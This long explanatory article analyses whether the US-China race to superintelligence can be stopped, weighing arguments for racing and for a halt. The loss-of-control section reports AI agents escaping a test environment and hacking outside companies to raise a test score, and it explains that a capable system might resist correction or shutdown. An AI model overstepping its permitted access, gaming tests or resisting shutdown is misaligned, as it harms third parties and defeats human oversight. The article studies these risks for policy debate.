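# Competition with China and whether the race to superintelligence can be stopped

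## The race to superintelligence and the argument from China

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Several American companies are working towards it, at least one large Chinese company has announced the same aim, and the American and Chinese governments both have a stake in who succeeds. Many researchers, and some of the people who run the companies, think humans could lose control of such a system, with consequences as severe as human extinction. Some of them nevertheless make the argument from China, which holds that the United States cannot stop because China would carry on and build superintelligence first.

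### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the milestone before superintelligence, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The definitions are loose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that researchers have no agreed definition of superintelligence, and a few writers think AGI is already here. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice.

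AGI matters to a race because it could do AI research, producing more capable AI that could then do better research. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Its end point, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. By September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process had started across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. The two statements are compatible because AI can do a growing share of the research without being fully autonomous. Rendall and colleagues call the runaway version by its usual name, an intelligence explosion, and include the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant idea has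 to get through procurement and production before it changes much. If AI progress does speed itself up, though, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work on their successors. Staying there takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. Frontier development needs thousands of such chips, and this scale and expense make compute the easiest part of AI development for an outsider to find and count.

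Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. An automated training process shapes an AI's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, without engineers writing the AI's goals themselves. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from those numbers why the system acted as it did or how it would act in a new situation. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. In a small-scale case in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety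 slowdown*. Nobody was hurt. Amodei worries that more capable systems could behave the same way, and that within six to twelve months they could be capable enough to take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

A halt, pause or moratorium stops work on more capable AI, but people could keep using the systems they already have. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

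On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official US language (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of AI, unchanged. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including a spam filter. The federal term therefore doesn't indicate whether a system outperforms anyone, and a federal "Super Intelligence" programme may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

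### Who is running

The leading American companies in the race are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Executives from all five, along with Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, met Trump at the White House around the signing, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies accepted a voluntary accord with internal controls, audits and board oversight, and that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

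The main Chinese companies in the race include Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which surveys Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". From these statements, jacquesthibs has the impression that China's AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in ASI. The Chinese government's aims are harder to determine. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but the article did not call for slowing down.

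### Companies race under a government, states do not

AI companies are in two races at once, one commercial and one between states. In the commercial race, they compete for customers, researchers and capital. A company that falls behind loses revenue and perhaps its independence, and its staff find jobs elsewhere. A state that falls behind a hostile rival may fear for its security or its survival as a free country. These stakes overlap. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, which gives Washington a commercial reason as well as a strategic one to keep its companies in the race.

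The larger difference is that a government can make companies stop racing, and it is hard to see what could do the same for governments. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition acknowledging that competitive pressure keeps any single lab from slowing down. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Regulation is a well-known way out for companies. A government can audit, fine or shut down a company, and because the same rule binds its competitors, a company that obeys does not fall behind. Competition sometimes helps too. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says that these rivals then take much more interest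 in the practice.

Rendall and colleagues accept that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety to save time, but they think this is much harder outside the borders of a sovereign state. States have no authority above them, so they have to rely on treaties, inspections, sanctions and threats, and enforce these on one another. Each step of Amodei's plan likewise requires wider cooperation. Anthropic could let in outside evaluators on its own, but common limits on the speed of progress would need all the companies in democratic countries to take part. They would also need government help, because some kinds of agreement between competitors raise legal problems. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, which Amodei proposes "to the extent this is possible".

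Congress has the power to restrain every AI company in the United States, and the standard argument against using it is that the country is also in a race with China. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Reuters for his remarks. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China.

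### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains lasting dominance.
2. China is close enough to get there first if the United States stops.
3. China would not stop.
4. No agreement to stop could be checked and enforced in time.
5. Coming second to China is worse than the dangers of racing.

So the United States should not halt. Few people state all five. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is the first premise, and Johnson's remark is mostly the second and third.

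The first premise is a claim about decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. An intelligence explosion might, for instance, cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by giving one state the means to find the rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. In the essay *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. The premise also has an unstated condition, that the winner stays in control of what it built. Rendall and colleagues observe that otherwise the superintelligence itself, rather than any state, may end up dominant.

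Premise 2 can be more or less true. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the true figure is higher, the United States could stop for longer without falling behind. They also say that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so China would not necessarily be about to win if it caught up.

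Premise 3 can be true even if China is not racing to superintelligence. If Chinese companies simply kept improving their products, China would in time pass an America that stood still, even with no particular interest in superintelligence. It would be good news if China were not racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, but they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

Premise 5 is a comparison, and people who agree on all the facts can differ over it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would again accept a double-digit risk of disaster to avoid losing. Whether racing is the better bet depends on how bad human extinction and Chinese domination would each be, and on how much racing changes the odds of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing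 adds 10 percentage points to the chance of extinction and takes 40 points off the chance of domination. Racing is then the better bet only if domination would be more than a quarter as bad as extinction. If racing instead added 30 points and removed 15, domination would have to be more than twice as bad as extinction.

Roussel and colleagues add that loss of control would harm the developer and its rival alike. This largely explains why the argument persuades people who fear superintelligence. If the United States stopped and China went on to build a system that nobody could control, Americans would suffer the catastrophe anyway, and the builder might be less careful. But the shared harm is also a reason not to race, since an American system that escaped control would be just as bad as a Chinese one.

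### Halting alone and halting together

A halt can be unilateral, where one party stops regardless of what its rivals do, or mutual, where rivals stop together, each on condition that the others do. Different parts of the argument from China apply to each.

The argument against a unilateral halt needs only premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. It doesn't need premise 4 because a unilateral halt involves no agreement to verify. But even if China would not stop merely because the United States had stopped, it might stop in exchange for an American halt. The argument against a mutual halt therefore also needs premise 4, that China could cheat without being caught or that the United States would catch it too late to respond. Premise 3 could instead be strengthened to say that China would refuse any deal on any terms, but that is a much bolder claim. Alibaba's spending plans are fair evidence that Chinese companies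 mean to continue, but hardly evidence that China would refuse any deal.

Public debate confuses a unilateral halt with a mutual one. After the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues). The institute may be right about a unilateral moratorium, but neither its argument nor Johnson's remark is an objection to a prohibition that also binds China. Roussel and colleagues distinguish two obstacles to a mutual halt: each state may still gain by defecting, and there may be no means of checking compliance. The obstacles are connected, because a state gains much less by defecting if the others will notice and respond before it finishes the work.

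A deal between the United States and China alone would also not be enough. Scher and colleagues, who have drafted a treaty led by the two countries, think a two-country deal would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. A law passed only in Washington would bind just one country. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Such a law would be a unilateral halt unless it included a clause making it depend on China doing the same, which would make it an offer of a mutual halt.

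In November, Amodei (2026) rejected both kinds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and building AI safely is possible. Only the first is the argument from China. The third reduces the expected harm from racing in premise 5, but people who think control is likely to fail cannot rely on it.

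Replies to the argument fall into four groups. The first accepts its premises and wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, with as much safety as its lead allows. The second wants to halt development because it thinks the danger outweighs any loss of position relative to China, and most of its members add that governments could verify a ban. The third would slow down only if China did too, and it includes Anthropic, which called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026. The fourth favors deterrence, with each power threatening to sabotage or attack any rival project that comes close to a decisive advantage.

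## The case for racing on

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the first full case for racing in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to an Aalborg University course guide.

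Aschenbrenner makes four arguments without distinguishing them, as do most people who have made the case since. Three concern military dominance, the values of whoever leads, and economic gain. The fourth is that a leader with a margin can take more safety precautions. The four rest on different premises of the argument from China, and some do not count against a halt that China joins.

Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, endorsed the idea. The first of 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX Rating", which moves orders to the front of the queue.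 The recommendation includes no safety condition. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. By the commission's definition, AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

### Military dominance

Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do in war, he uses the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If technology advanced ten years in each calendar year, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would put a country about as far ahead as the coalition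 was. Aschenbrenner expects that to be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, and in a fast intelligence explosion he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

This argument depends almost entirely on the tenfold speed-up. Without it, a two-year lead would put a country only two years ahead, and Aschenbrenner himself says that advantages elsewhere can outweigh an ordinary technology. He also accepts that the limits of science and practical frictions could slow progress.

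The argument is a version of premise 1, that the first to superintelligence gains lasting dominance, and it also needs China to be a serious competitor. Aschenbrenner thought China could become one by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions" of the Communist Party, but he wanted the United States to assume an all-out Chinese effort. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the Manhattan Project idea, similarly told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. These assumptions are sensible when planning for a bad case, but they aren't evidence for premises 2 and 3.

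If the premises hold, the military argument is a strong objection to a unilateral halt. As an objection to a mutual halt, it also depends on premise 4, that no agreement could be enforced in time. Aschenbrenner argues for that premise. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because by the time both governments take AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety, both will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He thinks an AI treaty would be like a ban on all nuclear weapons, which would be less stable than the arms control of the 1980s. Each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons then, so cheating by building some more would have gained it little. Under a total ban, the first country to cheat could overpower all the others.

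Yet Aschenbrenner ends by proposing an agreement with China. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI and rules for safety. This deal would also need inspections, but he trusts it more than an early treaty because the United States would by then be strong enough to enforce it. His objection to a mutual halt is therefore mostly about whether equally strong countries could enforce one.

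### The values of whoever leads

Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could police a population with millions of robots, screen every citizen for dissent and command an army that would never rebel. Past dictatorships ended in coups, revolts or defeats, but this one might not end. He favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. He says he is not relying on the claim that "our values are better".

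When Axios asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He accepted there were risks along the way, but his reply addressed who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, went further and said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

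This argument supports premise 5, that coming second is worse than the dangers of racing. It also depends on premise 1, because a Chinese lead that faded after a year would not make anyone's rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues think the fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution would prevent this. But he fears a Chinese monopoly because nobody could correct its mistakes, and that reason applies to any monopoly whose owner is not constrained by elections and courts.

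A mutual halt would keep either side from pulling further ahead, so the values argument counts against a halt only if China could cheat. It is possible to want democracies to lead and still support a halt. Anthropic, for example, insists in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and warns that the best models could otherwise enable "automated repression at scale", but it has also called for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause.

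### Economic gain

The economic argument for racing on does not depend on China. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements. The American ban would be unilateral, since it would not wait for those agreements. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, replied the same day that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026).

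Patients would wait longer for those medicines whether or not China had stopped too. Castro's point therefore counts against a mutual halt as much as a unilateral one, and it doesn't depend on any of the five premises. Its weakness is that much of the benefit doesn't require superintelligence. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) offers as evidence that today's systems already drive breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research, but a halt would leave those systems in use. It would delay the further gains from more capable systems, or give them up if the ban were permanent. Those gains could be very large, but people would enjoy them only if they could control the systems.

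A second economic argument is about relative position, and it does need premises 2 and 3. ITIF added that an American ban would "hand China a strategic advantage" without removing the underlying risks. The American Enterprise Institute had already objected to a unilateral moratorium in nearly the same words. When calls for a ban returned in September 2026, its commentator James Pethokoukis dismissed them as inevitable in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), tracing them to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. His account of their motives doesn't address whether they are right about the danger. His colleague Bronwyn Howell, in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), wanted AI leaders to find their own solutions without politicians. But the institute also published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay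 Ahead of China*, which says the United States should secure "reciprocal Chinese restraint" if it is considering a pause.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, applies the competitive argument to delays far shorter than a halt. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he warns that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk. He says rivals copy innovations within months and customers always want the best model, so even a two-month advantage is very valuable. This is a good commercial reason to hurry, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 1. If rivals copy everything within months, no lead lasts unless AI begins to improve itself faster than others can copy it, a possibility Zuckerberg takes seriously. He also states premise 5 almost outright when he says that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a bigger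 and longer-lasting security problem than any specific problem in developing it, though he gives no estimate of either.

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, used the argument that August against a regulator. He wrote that an AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. It would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, answers that China's rules on data labelling and AI-generated content are already stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material quite strictly. Both examples count against Sacks's general claim that safety rules make countries lose races, but neither shows that China would accept limits on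 frontier development.

Many of the people who make these arguments would profit from a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China to press for military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Some of the people making these arguments surely believe them, and their premises may still be true, but their financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

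### Whether a lead buys safety

The remaining argument is aimed at people who fear loss of control. Aschenbrenner expects that developers will need to slow down at some critical point in the intelligence explosion. They might, for example, delay by six months or move much of their compute to alignment research, which tries to make an AI's goals match those its developers intend. A country two years ahead would have time for this, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would rush through the most dangerous period. He concludes that the United States should build up a lead now so that it can "cash in" part of it later.

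He favors waiting because, during an intelligence explosion, automated researchers could do far more alignment work in a month than people can today, and they could do it on the systems that pose the danger. A pause now might use up the lead before anyone knew what to look for.

The argument assumes premise 3, that China would not slow down too, and it supports premise 5 by making racing look less dangerous. Premise 2 is a problem for it. If China is close behind, the United States has little lead to use for safety research, and if China is far behind, the United States can already stop for a while without being overtaken. Using up a lead is itself a temporary unilateral slowdown, so the argument counts only against a unilateral halt that comes too early or outlasts the lead. It does not count against a mutual halt that holds, because the United States would then get time for safety research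 without giving up any of its lead.

For the plan to work, the leader has to use part of its lead to delay at some point, and the remaining lead must still be enough to feel safe. On Aschenbrenner's figures, a two-year lead minus a six-month delay leaves eighteen months. Scher and colleagues think an American pause could last six months before a Chinese company caught up, in which case the same delay would leave nothing. Aschenbrenner's military argument makes a delay even harder to accept. A government that believes a few months could decide who dominates the world has a strong reason to keep every month of its lead, especially in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when each month brings the most progress. The leader avoids this problem only if its lead is much longer than the decisive margin.

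Rendall and colleagues find two further assumptions in the plan. One is that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. Aschenbrenner himself notes that states would have a big incentive to disable a rival's data centres before the rival gained a permanent lead. The other is that Washington would regard safety as an important goal.

Developers do sometimes slow down for safety. After its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. That pause followed a public incident, though, and a delay of weeks sets a company back much less than one of six months. Zuckerberg concedes that if American companies extend their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". He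 wants companies to "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour from a self-improving system, but he doesn't say how long they should stop or who would make them. A promise to be careful later is worth more if it specifies which test result would trigger a pause and gives someone the power to order it.

### Trump's position from September to November 2026

In the United States, the president would hold much of that power. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that the Trump administration had announced it was pursuing "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Trump's statements that autumn partly support this judgment.

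On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). On that view there is no need to weigh premise 5, because racing carries no great danger to compare with the danger of losing. Ten days later, on the day he received Chinese president Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he would maintain his long opposition to guardrails.

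By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

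Trump had gone from denying the danger to saying that someone must manage it, but his position on keeping the lead over China had not changed. His November condition rules out a long unilateral halt and probably any plan to use up most of the lead on safety. A limit that bound China equally would meet the condition, but it would still have to overcome his opposition to robust regulation.

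## The case for a halt

People who want to stop the race think it matters much less who is ahead. In their view, superintelligence would endanger the country that built it about as much as the country that came second, so a longer American lead would not make Americans much safer. Their most complete argument starts from the same beliefs about military power as Aschenbrenner's.

### The Manhattan Trap

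*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) grants two assumptions that supporters of a race need. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. The paper argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

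Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if the system improved very quickly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a nuclear-armed rival could still threaten to retaliate. A country racing for this advantage would have to avoid a war, then keep control of the system, then keep its own political order intact.

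War comes first because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and bet that the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out for the United States, none of which helps the case for racing:

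- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide how far it had got. This would be very hard, because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

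If Chinese spies can steal American work on superintelligence, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower its builder's own army. It would also have to improve fast enough to stay ahead of every rival's AI, leaving little time to check whether methods that controlled a weaker system still worked.

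Even a superintelligence that its developers could control would endanger democracy at home. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. A race would also push them to build it quickly and in secret, without public oversight. These dangers undercut the usual reason for wanting to beat China, which is to protect democracy.

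The risks compound because a country has to get through all three. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of getting through each one, its chance of getting through them all would be only about half. China would face the same risks. Its leaders might not care about democratic oversight, but they would have good reason to fear a faction that controlled the system.

None of this shows that a country should stop alone, as Katzke and Futerman's own example illustrates. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if they hold back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build it. That result depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. If Chinese developers would also lose control 10% of the time, stopping alone is the better choice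 if extinction is more than two and a quarter times as bad as Chinese dominance.

If both countries stop, neither runs these risks. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and races only because it fears the other won't. They think the United States can keep competing for a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

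The argument assumes that governments are running the race, so it is weaker against the race as it stands in 2026. Companies are racing too, and they could reach superintelligence while officials on both sides still think of it as science fiction. War would then be less likely, but the other two dangers would remain.

### How the winner could lose

Rendall and colleagues also list three dangers, but the first on their list is being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A country that is ahead today would risk its lead if it provoked a rival that was not yet trying its hardest.

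The second danger they describe is war, which could happen even if no one gains a decisive advantage. Racing would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

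Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop a rival's project. Officials may not take superintelligence seriously, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless data centres. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival's project.

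The third danger, loss of control, is new. The weapons in earlier arms races had no goals of their own. Nuclear war could have destroyed both superpowers, but somebody had to start it, and each side could deter the other. With superintelligence, a country could win the race without a war and still be overpowered by the system it had built. The system would not need to be hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who bears ants no malice but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

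In an ordinary arms race, getting further ahead usually makes a country more secure, at least until its rival panics. In a race to superintelligence, the haste that produces a lead also makes losing control of AI more likely. Because that would harm both sides, each country has a stake in its rival's safety. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the case for sharing ways to control AI is similar.

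They don't call for a ban themselves. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and they think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. They doubt that a halt could last, but that doesn't weaken their reasons for wanting the race to stop.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only on two conditions: scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it.

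The Statement doesn't name a country, set a date or specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well, but under the second, even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would stay prohibited until the public accepted it.

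*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the early signatories. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The total has since passed 71,000. The most interesting signatories for the argument from China are Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Both worked for years on American security, though signing did not commit them to a halt that China refused to join.

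### What the polls asked

The Institute published a poll alongside the Statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It described "superhuman AI" to them as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also told them that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters promised enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

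Of the respondents, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Of all respondents, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were content for development to continue, and 16% were ambivalent. However, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

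Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 5% want development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people who would leave development to normal business processes and people with no clear view.

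Other polls that don't mention China had similar results. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, from the summer of 2025, found that 67% favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters Bryson Gillette surveyed in late September 2026 were against companies building superintelligence.

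When a question mentions a cost in the race with China, the wording matters more:

- A Fox News poll offered a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters chose care, Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports.
- A Politico poll described falling behind as a possible price of slowing down. Respondents split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
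- Change Research forced a choice in April 2026, and most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

The second and third questions describe a nearly unilateral slowdown, so they may understate support for a halt that China joined. Support for a complete stop might also be lower than support for caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported majority support for the bill. The two results are hard to reconcile unless many voters see the bill's pause as a slowdown.

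### Stopping until it is safe, or stopping at a limit

Supporters of a halt disagree about where it should start and what should end it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants frontier development to stop until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, aims to prevent its "premature" creation. Others would set a limit on AI's capabilities. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, has argued against developing superhuman general-purpose AI at all. The Sanders–Casar bill includes both a temporary pause and a permanent ban.

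A capability limit lets companies keep improving their products until they reach it, but somebody has to measure how capable a system is before it crosses the limit. This would be hardest during recursive self-improvement, when a system just below the limit might not stay there for long. MIRI's approach avoids having to guess where the danger begins, but it stops useful work much earlier, and everyone still has to agree on what would count as proof of safety.

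### What a halt would cost

A halt that waits for scientists to agree might never end. Nobody can test the controls on a system that nobody is allowed to build, and Aschenbrenner expects the most useful safety research to happen on advanced systems. Supporters can answer that researchers still have plenty to study, because existing AI already misbehaves in ways they don't fully understand. A permanent halt would be the right choice if the problem had no solution, but a mistake if scientists solved it and governments kept the ban anyway. Agreeing in advance on the tests that would end the halt would make that mistake less likely, but the Statement doesn't include any.

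The loss of medical and economic gains is a more serious objection. Many signatories answer that AI tools built for particular problems, such as curing a disease, can provide these benefits. This is partly right, but they might work more slowly than a superintelligence or miss discoveries it would make. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 58% of respondents thought ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

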